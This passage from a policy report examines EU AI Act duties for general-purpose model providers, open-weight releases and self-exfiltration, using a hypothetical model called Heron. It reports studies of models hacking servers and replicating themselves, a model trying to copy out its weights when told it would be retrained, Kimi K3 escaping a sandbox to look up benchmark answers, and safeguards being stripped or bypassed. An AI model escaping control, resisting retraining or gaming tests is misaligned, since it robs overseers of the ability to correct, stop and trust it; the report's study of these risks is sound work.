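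Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of any size, although it exempts some openly licensed models from part of the paperwork. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations, and give this to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
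- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The second duty is directly connected to human oversight. The firm in Lyon cannot make its ranking tool understandable to the hospital's recruiter, as Article 14 requires, if it knows nothing about Heron's limits. Article 53 gives the firm a legal claim to some of this information, whereas the 2021 proposal contained only a request for cooperation. Kutterer asks why companies that build on narrow models did not get a similar right, since they may face the same problems, such as biased training data, and still have to rely on contracts.

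Article 53 is of limited use for hazards in training, however. It requires a provider to record its evaluation results, but not to carry out any evaluations or to act on the results.

### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under the European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024).

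They must evaluate the model using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Heron's developer might, for example, try to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, or give it an opportunity to interfere with the computers around it. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 114* shows that lawmakers wanted these evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". But testing before release cannot reveal everything about a model. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market.

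The second duty, the broadest, requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, be able to spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights.

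The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* states that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model" and increase with its capabilities and reach. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. It also mentions the danger of models "self-replicating" (copying themselves) or "training other models". Lawmakers had thus considered loss of control, self-exfiltration and the use of one model to build another, none of which requires a deployer.

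A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but it helps courts and authorities interpret one. If Heron's provider ignored self-replication, the AI Office could cite Recital 110 as evidence that an Article 55 assessment should cover this risk. The provider might answer that a particular risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Kutterer foresaw this kind of dispute. Most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4 in 2023 had already appeared in smaller models, and self-replication was still hypothetical.

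A hazard in training must also be large enough to count as a systemic risk. If Heron deleted a week of the developer's research, that would be a serious problem for the company but probably not a systemic risk for the EU. The case for calling it systemic would be much stronger if the same behaviour could corrupt safety tests on which the release of later models depended.

The third duty is to keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to such harm, but the final definition leaves out these near misses. If Heron broke out of its sandbox and engineers stopped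 it before it caused any harm, the developer could argue that Article 55 did not require a report.

Finally, providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty is mainly meant to stop thieves and hackers from stealing the weights, but better control over who and what can copy them should also make self-exfiltration harder.

Article 55 states all four duties in general terms and does not specify which tests are good enough, how much risk is acceptable or when a developer must stop training. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, and what the article requires in practice depends largely on that code. People also disagree about when the duties begin, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

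### Whether oversight duties have "moved"

People sometimes describe this history as a move of responsibility from deployers to providers. The three articles show why that is only partly right.

| | Article 14 | Article 26 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The provider of a high-risk system | The deployer of a high-risk system | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
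| What triggers the duty? | The system's intended purpose | Use of a system with such a purpose | The model's capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission designation |
| Which period matters? | Design, with a view to oversight during use | Use | Development, placing on the market and use |
| What must they do? | Build in or specify measures that let people understand, override and stop the system | Assign competent staff, follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model |
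| Does the article require human oversight? | Yes, by design | Yes, by assigning people | Not by name |
| From when does it apply? | 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses | 2 December 2027 for the same uses | 2 August 2025 |

The duties of model providers are an addition rather than a transfer from deployers, since the 2021 proposal contained nothing like Article 55. Deployers' duties became stricter during the same negotiations, because Article 26 requires them to choose trained people for oversight and the proposal did not. If the Rotterdam hospital buys the ranking tool, it will still need its recruiter, however thoroughly the Californian developer tests Heron. Article 55 may never help a few unfairly rejected nurses, because their rejection is not a systemic risk at EU level.

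The word "moved" describes lawmakers' attention more accurately. In 2021 they focused almost entirely on systems and their purposes. By 2024 they had also accepted that a model's capabilities could justify regulation before anyone had chosen a use for it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, states that the law regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

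The timetable has made the contrast look sharper, because the model rules took effect first even though lawmakers added them last. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and the other listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the human oversight requirements unchanged, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the reform as largely cosmetic and thinks the EU mainly gained time. Heron's provider already has duties under Article 55, but the hospital does not have to assign anyone to human oversight under Article 26 until the new date.

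The rules for models do not include a duty of human oversight. Neither the Parliament's general principle nor its requirement of corrigibility survived as a binding article. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks but lets them choose how. Heron's developer might comply by having trained engineers watch the run day and night with the authority to halt it. It might also use automated monitoring with no one present, if it could show that this kept the risk low enough.

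## 2023–2026: Models whose weights are published

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access, under a noncommercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove those already on people's computers.

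That July, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for general download. The timeline of important open-weight models in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) has ten entries between January 2025 and August 2026, nine of them from Chinese companies. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for developers who also publish their training data and code, which few leading developers do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

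### A gap of a few months

Open models now trail closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a composite index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

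Other estimates vary with what the researchers measured. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026. In *Open-weight models*, it put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may have trained, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind what the leading developers use internally.

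The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability directly. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open models from 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI regards the gap as time to prepare. If a closed model first manages a certain kind of intrusion in January, a hospital should expect a model without safeguards to manage it between May and August.

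AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organisations, of which there are many.

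### Nobody left to oversee the copy

If the Californian developer publishes Heron's weights, it can no longer monitor or recall the copies that other people run. It can issue a corrected version, but people with the old one need not install it.

Some safeguards remain in published weights, chiefly a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can train those refusals away, often easily, according to AISI. Some open models refuse little to begin with. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

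The same article reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, from xAI and Google. Unlike developers who have published their models' weights, xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for all their users at once.

Publication also weakens oversight by deployers in some cases. If the hospital in Rotterdam ran its ranking tool on its own servers with a downloaded copy of Heron, its recruiter could oversee the rankings as well as before. But a man who runs Heron at home for his own purposes is not a deployer, so a deployer's oversight duties don't apply to him.

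A ransomware gang is a harder case because it might technically be a deployer, since extortion is hardly a "personal non-professional activity". Even then, it would owe no duty of human oversight, because breaking into networks is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the duty did apply, the gang would probably not appoint a conscientious overseer. Criminal law already forbids what the gang does, but the gang is hard to find, and Heron's developer no longer has the logs that might have helped.

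Such an attacker would not need much money. Researchers at Epoch AI used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that plans to publish its weights has to put its protections in place before release. It can train the model to refuse, which has the weakness just described, or try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous skill.

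Moonshot tried the second approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and the reinforcement learning environments, but kept general programming. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot then ran its own test, in which models have to find and exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

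| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Yet the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had three months earlier. Moonshot had kept the model's general coding skills, and finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as fixing one. A developer probably can't remove much more hacking ability this way without making the model worse at programming, which few developers would accept.

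Moonshot compares more favorably with DeepSeek. On this test, Moonshot's unfiltered model would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's, while the version it published was worse. The filtering may therefore have kept Moonshot from raising the level of hacking ability that anyone can download. Not raising that level is a reasonable standard for a single company but a poor one for a whole industry, because each developer can justify its model by pointing to the last release, and the level still rises whenever one of them doesn't filter.

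Somebody could also try to teach a downloaded copy what Moonshot left out. That should be harder than removing refusals, because the model has to learn something new, but Moonshot's percentages don't show how much harder. Filtering also does little to change how a model itself behaves. Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, and a model trained on less hacking material might still cheat when it gets the chance.

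### What the Act asks of open models

The AI Act does not forbid anyone to publish weights. For less powerful models it even reduces the provider's duties, because lawmakers thought that open models help research and the economy and already provide much of the transparency the Act wants. The guidelines of the European Commission explain which duties fall away:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
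|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

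To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must let anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model for free. A research-only licence like LLaMA's in 2023 would not qualify, nor would one that requires large companies to buy a separate licence. The provider may still prohibit uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. It must also publish information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limits. A firm like the one in Lyon therefore loses its legal right to documentation but should still be able to find the essential information online.

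The exemptions do not apply to models classified as having systemic risk. A provider cannot avoid this classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the provider's duty to reduce the risk.

But a capable model can stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations if it is distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Under the guidelines, the developer has to count the computing used to produce those outputs, but not the far larger amount used to train the stronger model. If the outputs are publicly accessible, it doesn't have to count the computing that produced them either. This matters for open models because, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers of illicit distillation. If such a model stayed under the threshold, the Commission might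 have to designate it before the stricter duties applied.

Article 55 is hard to apply to models with published weights. The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, but once Heron's weights are public, its developer has few ways to do so and can take most measures only before publication. Whether to publish is therefore the most important safety decision, and Article 55 initially leaves it to the provider. The Commission can demand that a provider recall a model from the market, which would stop new downloads from the provider's own page but would not delete existing copies.

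### When a modifier becomes a provider

Other people will modify Heron once they have the weights, and the Act might treat some of them as providers of a new model. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb sets the threshold for the modification's computing power at a third of what the original training used.

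Assume that Heron's training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about the same as Llama 3.1. The line is then at

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10²⁵.

A small company in Turin downloads Heron and trains it further, using 10²¹ operations. The line is higher than that by a factor of

1.27 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²¹ ≈ 12,700.

If Heron also had as many weights as Llama 3.1, the company could train it on about 410 million tokens with 10²¹ operations, compared with 15.6 trillion tokens in the original run. If the company neither knew Heron's training compute nor could estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines would instead be a third of 10²⁵ operations, which is still about 3,300 times what the company used.

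For most modifications, this result is sensible. If the Turin company has trained Heron on the vocabulary of Italian tax law, making the company evaluate the model for loss of control benefits nobody. The law firm CMS makes the same distinction in *General-purpose AI models*, where a company that does modest fine-tuning for a customer chatbot is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model. CMS advises such companies to record why their changes fall below the threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach that threshold.

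The rule of thumb works badly for safeguards because removing a refusal takes far less computing than building a new ability. A modification could make Heron much more dangerous while using thousands of times too little computing to count. The Commission could respond that the one-third figure is only an indication, and that its real test includes a significant change in systemic risk. On that reading, the Turin company could become the provider by publishing a version of Heron without safeguards, however little computing it had used. The company would answer that it had relied on the only number in the guidelines. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

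Another reading puts the responsibility back on the original developer. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, Heron's developer would have to assess, before publication, how dangerous Heron would be with its safeguards removed. This assessment is probably the most useful thing Article 55 can require of an open-weight provider, since a criminal would use the version without safeguards.

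If a modifier crosses the threshold, its Article 53 duties cover only the modification. For a systemic-risk model like Heron, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. None of these duties apply to people who keep the modified model to themselves, because they have not placed it on the market, so the ransomware gang could retrain Heron completely without becoming its provider.

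### The case for openness

Open weights also make some kinds of oversight easier. Outside researchers can examine the model itself instead of sending it questions through a company's service, and AISI, despite its warnings, relies on open weights for some of its own safety research. The hospital in Rotterdam could run Heron without sending applicants' details to California. Nobody could change the hospital's copy without its knowledge, so the faults its recruiter learned to spot in March would still be the ones to look for in June.

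The scrutiny has limits, though. Because leading developers rarely publish their training data, outsiders cannot check for themselves what Moonshot removed.

Competition is another benefit, although the lower prices it brings help attackers as much as hospitals. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the leading closed one on a common index, at 60% of the price. The savings can be much larger, as in AISI's simulated attacks, where one long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

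Open models also reach people whom the large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone.

Even well-funded customers can lose access to a closed model. Fortune reported that in 2026 the American government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. A European company that had built its product on Fable would have had no say in this, but with a downloaded model it could have kept working.

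People disagree most about security. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, arguing that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can (The Next Web).

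Papadatos has the stronger argument where hospitals are concerned. A defender has to find a flaw, test the repair and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. But Papadatos concludes only that developers should not publish models with dangerous capabilities, which would still allow the cassava model and thousands like it. The case for openness is a good argument against banning open weights altogether. It is much weaker for the few models whose misuse could do great harm, because independent scrutiny may reveal a danger, but nobody can recall the copies.

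### Developers outside the Code and outside Europe

Most of the companies behind the leading open models have not signed the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. In September 2026, the signatories listed in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) included Mistral, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which have published weights. Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, were not listed. Of the six companies that made the ten recent models in Lambert's timeline, only OpenAI had signed. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025).

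A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the law. According to the guidelines, a provider that uploads a general-purpose model to a public repository for download in the EU has placed it on the market, wherever the provider is based. A provider that has not signed has to show in some other way how it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

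Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open weights make evaluation easier, because the AI Office can download the model and test it without asking the developer for access. Collecting a fine is harder if the developer has no office, staff or money in Europe. The Commission probably has less influence over a developer that only publishes weights than over one like Moonshot, which also sells access to its models and may not want to lose European customers.

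China may be better placed to restrain its own developers. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that look for software vulnerabilities (AsiaOne). If the final rules cover publicly downloadable weights, they could limit Chinese companies' releases more directly than a European fine would.

A foreign developer can also try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU in its terms. If the firm in Lyon still built its ranking tool on such a model and sold the tool in Europe, the Commission would treat the firm as the provider of both the model and the tool. If the model were one with systemic risk, the firm would then owe the duties in Article 55, including evaluating the model, which it had not trained.

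## 2023–2026: Self-exfiltration, or a model copying itself out

In self-exfiltration, a model copies out weights that its developer meant to keep, whereas a developer that publishes weights chooses to give up control of them. Suppose the Californian developer sells Heron only through an API, and also lets it work as an agent on some of the company's own computers. Heron would exfiltrate itself if it used that access to copy its weights to a server outside the company.

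### What counts as self-exfiltration

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses one term, "(self-)exfiltration", for both a model taking its own weights and other people taking them. The term covers access as well as transfer, so it would apply if Heron opened its stored weights without permission, even if it never moved them.

The cases differ in who can prevent them. In a theft, outsiders break in and take the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes attackers who have already broken into a server running the model and must send the weights out over its network. In a leak, someone with legitimate access passes the weights on, as apparently happened with LLaMA in 2023.

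Heron could also do damage on other people's computers while its weights stayed in California, where the developer could stop it by shutting it down. Models that act outside their test environment, as in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, have exfiltrated themselves only if their weights leave too.

Agents might also run unnoticed on the developer's own machines, which doesn't require copying their weights elsewhere. *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calls this a "rogue deployment" and concludes that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one.

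Self-replication is a broader term than self-exfiltration. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself, including its weights, code and the software it needs to run, on other machines without human supervision. An open-weight model can do this without exfiltrating anything, since its weights are already public.

### Four steps, measured one at a time

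To copy itself out, a model would have to obtain its weights, move them, find computing power elsewhere and keep running on it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions for the ability to replicate and gather resources, and found them ineffective at both.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of whether a model can obtain weights, obtain computing power, copy a model onto it and keep it running. One task is to buy computing power from a cloud company, and another is to pass a financial service's identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows 11 of the tests over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining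 money and computing power, and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running.

A score of 60% on separate tests does not mean a 60% chance of escape. If a model had that chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four with a probability of

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13,

or about one attempt in eight. The true figure could be lower, because the later steps are harder and the model would also have to avoid detection, or higher, if it could retry a failed step.

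### Copying from server to server

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research combined several of the steps. They set up a server with a deliberate security flaw and instructed a model to break in and install a working copy of an AI model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Successes, out of all runs | Success rate without refusals |
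|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight and smaller | 16 of 59 | 33% |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. That is the right way to measure ability, but it gives some models a higher success rate than they had across all runs. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only 15% of all its runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the figures for closed models are probably already too low.

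The researchers gave the Claude and GPT models Qwen's weights to install, because these models ran on their developers' servers and could not reach their own weights. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could break into an easy target and set up a model there. It does not show that Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic, which self-exfiltration would require. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, but anyone can download those.

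The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Given one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. In separate tests of the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, where the flaws were different.

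Even a low success rate could let such copies multiply if each one produced more than one successor before somebody shut it down. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. A successful attempt took 30 to 60 minutes, so finding 17 suitable servers would be a bigger obstacle than time.

### Whether models try

These experiments measured what models can do when instructed. There is less evidence on whether a model would try to copy itself without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests.

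Researchers have induced self-exfiltration attempts in controlled tests. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This is evidence that a model can become inclined to do this, but the test gave it a strong and unusual motive.

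*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 models that had to keep a service running under threat of termination. Mistral-small-3.1 copied itself in every trial and Qwen-2.5-72b in 80% of them, but both kept adding copies inside the deployment that was about to close, and neither escaped. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in 20% of trials and used too many resources in 80%. The models' task was to keep the service available, so the extra copies may reflect a poor attempt at that task more than self-preservation, though they can still take up computers that other people need.

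Leading developers have given self-replication less weight in their release decisions as models' measured ability to do it has risen. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated this ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The EU's Code, by contrast, lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, a risk every signatory must assess.

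### Large files, scarce chips and easy targets

The first sceptical argument is about size. If Heron had as many weights as Llama 3.1 and stored each in two bytes, they would take up

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes.

If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the relevant servers to one megabyte per second, copying the file would take more than nine days. *Aggressive Compression* assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, so an alarm on the fifth day could still come in time. But compression weakens this protection. If somebody shrank Heron to a quarter of its size, the transfer would take just over two days.

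The copy would also need somewhere to run. The models in the Palisade experiments needed one or two data-centre chips, at a total rental cost of $1 to $8 an hour. The most capable models may need many more, and a cluster of that size is harder to use unnoticed. Air and colleagues concede that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. They think the main practical obstacle is probably finding such a server with a flaw the model can exploit, and they did not test that step.

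Their targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw, ran no defensive software, and stored login details where real websites rarely do. The instructions included the target's address. The UK AI Security Institute also calls its own tests simplified, and in 2025 it judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

The sceptics are probably right that the published tests do not show a leading closed model escaping from a well-defended company. Their case is weaker as a forecast, because Claude's success rate on the same easy target rose from 6% to 81% across models released nine months apart, and smaller models are improving too. The scarcity of chips also offers little protection inside a large developer, where an agent may already be running near thousands of them.

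### Why the deployer's duty finds nobody

Suppose a copy of Heron does get out and runs on a rented server, paying its own bills. Nobody is using it under their authority, so it has no deployer. The company that rents out the server may not know what is running on it. The hospital in Rotterdam is still the deployer of its ranking tool, but suspending the tool would not stop the copy. Even if a court found that the copy had a deployer, the oversight duty would cover only high-risk uses.

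*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian report, points out that the actions of such copies may still be attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, although no one oversees them any more. Holding that organisation responsible might help a victim get compensation, but it would not let anyone stop the copies, because no party has the power to enforce a shutdown across all the computers involved.

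Deployers can take precautions before a model tries to copy itself out. The Australian report suggests limiting the resources an agent can use, how many agents can run and how much they can spend, and using a less capable model where one is good enough. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend giving a system only the access and permissions it needs for its task. They prefer this to waiting for a dangerous ability to appear, because researchers do not agree on which abilities, or what level of them, would be enough for loss of control.

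Such limits are most useful when a company runs an open-weight agent on its own servers. They can do little about a closed model, because the customer never holds its weights. The Australian report concludes that rogue replication "sits at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address", and that judging which models are capable enough to be dangerous is more a job for developers and safety researchers.

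Prevention therefore falls mainly to whoever holds the weights. Heron's developer controls the storage, the network and the model's permissions before an escape, but controls none of these for the escaped copy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) illustrates the problem with a scenario in which researchers notice unusual use of computing power and try to isolate a model, but find that several copies are already running elsewhere.

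### The Code's security commitment

Whether one escaped copy amounts to "loss of control" depends on the definition. The Code's definition covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which seems to fit. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, so a copy that a cloud company later switched off would not qualify. The *Playbook* would call that case a "deviation". It reserves "loss of control" for damage on a national scale, above roughly $1.4 billion, that is difficult or impossible to contain.

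The cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) is largely unaffected by this argument, because it applies without anyone first having to assess how much harm a particular escape would do. Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how a signatory can meet that duty.

The provider must first decide which attackers its security should withstand. At a minimum, these include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code describes the latter as comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Insiders include AI models as well as people, so Heron counts as one. Foreign states are not on the minimum list, but the provider must add any other attackers it expects, and a leading developer would struggle to argue that no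 government wanted its weights.

An appendix then lists measures, including these:

| Danger | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| Copies going astray | Keep a register of every device and place that stores the weights, with alerts if somebody copies them to a device the company does not manage |
| Theft from storage or during use | Encrypt the weights, decrypt them only into temporary memory, and restrict access to data centres |
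| Theft through programs that can reach the weights | Approve only the people and software that need access, check the list at least every six months, and limit how fast data can leave |
| Untrustworthy staff | Run background checks and train employees to recognise and report insider threats |
| Self-exfiltration | Put sandboxes around the model |
| Sabotage of training | Check the training data for signs of tampering |

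A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. This flexibility is sensible because companies use different computer systems, but it makes compliance harder for outsiders to check.

Sandboxes are the only measure the appendix lists specifically against self-exfiltration, and the escapes by one of Anthropic's models and by Kimi K3 suggest that sandboxes alone would be weak protection. The measures against human thieves probably matter as much, because an alert about an unauthorised copy or a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model makes the transfer. They work less well if the developer has permitted the model to handle weights as part of its job.

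The commitment applies throughout a model's life, including development before release, and ends only when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. But the provider may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable, and the Code sets no dates or levels of ability for the stages. Five weeks into pre-training, Heron might have much lighter protection than at release. Lighter protection saves money while the weights are worth little to a thief, but it is risky if Heron's abilities improve faster than the developer tests them.

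Any model less capable than at least one model whose weights are public is also exempt. The best open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so Heron could qualify soon after its release. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download a better model instead. It makes less sense for self-exfiltration, because a model that has broken out of its developer's network may have damaged or exposed other things on the way, including the weights of its successor.

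If Heron exfiltrated itself and its developer had signed the Code, the developer would have to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The Code treats self-exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right. The Act might not require a report if the developer caught the copy before it did any damage, because the Act's definition of a reportable incident leaves out near misses.

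## 2023–2026: Risks in training and in the developer's own use

A model can also cause harm without leaving its developer's computers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) argued that developers should test models for serious dangers while still training them. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper pointed out that many plans for governing AI, including the draft AI Act's list of high-risk uses, focus on the setting in which people use a system. But a model that is good enough at hacking or deception could be dangerous in a setting that looks harmless.

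Under Shevlane and colleagues' proposal, Heron's developer would first test smaller models and try to forecast the large one's abilities. During the training run, it would test Heron at regular intervals for dangerous abilities and any inclination to use them. If the results were bad enough, it would pause the run to find out why, and might then change the training data or settle for a weaker model. In their only sentence on internal use, they suggested that even a coding assistant for the developer's own engineers could need testing before use, since it might insert subtle flaws into their code.

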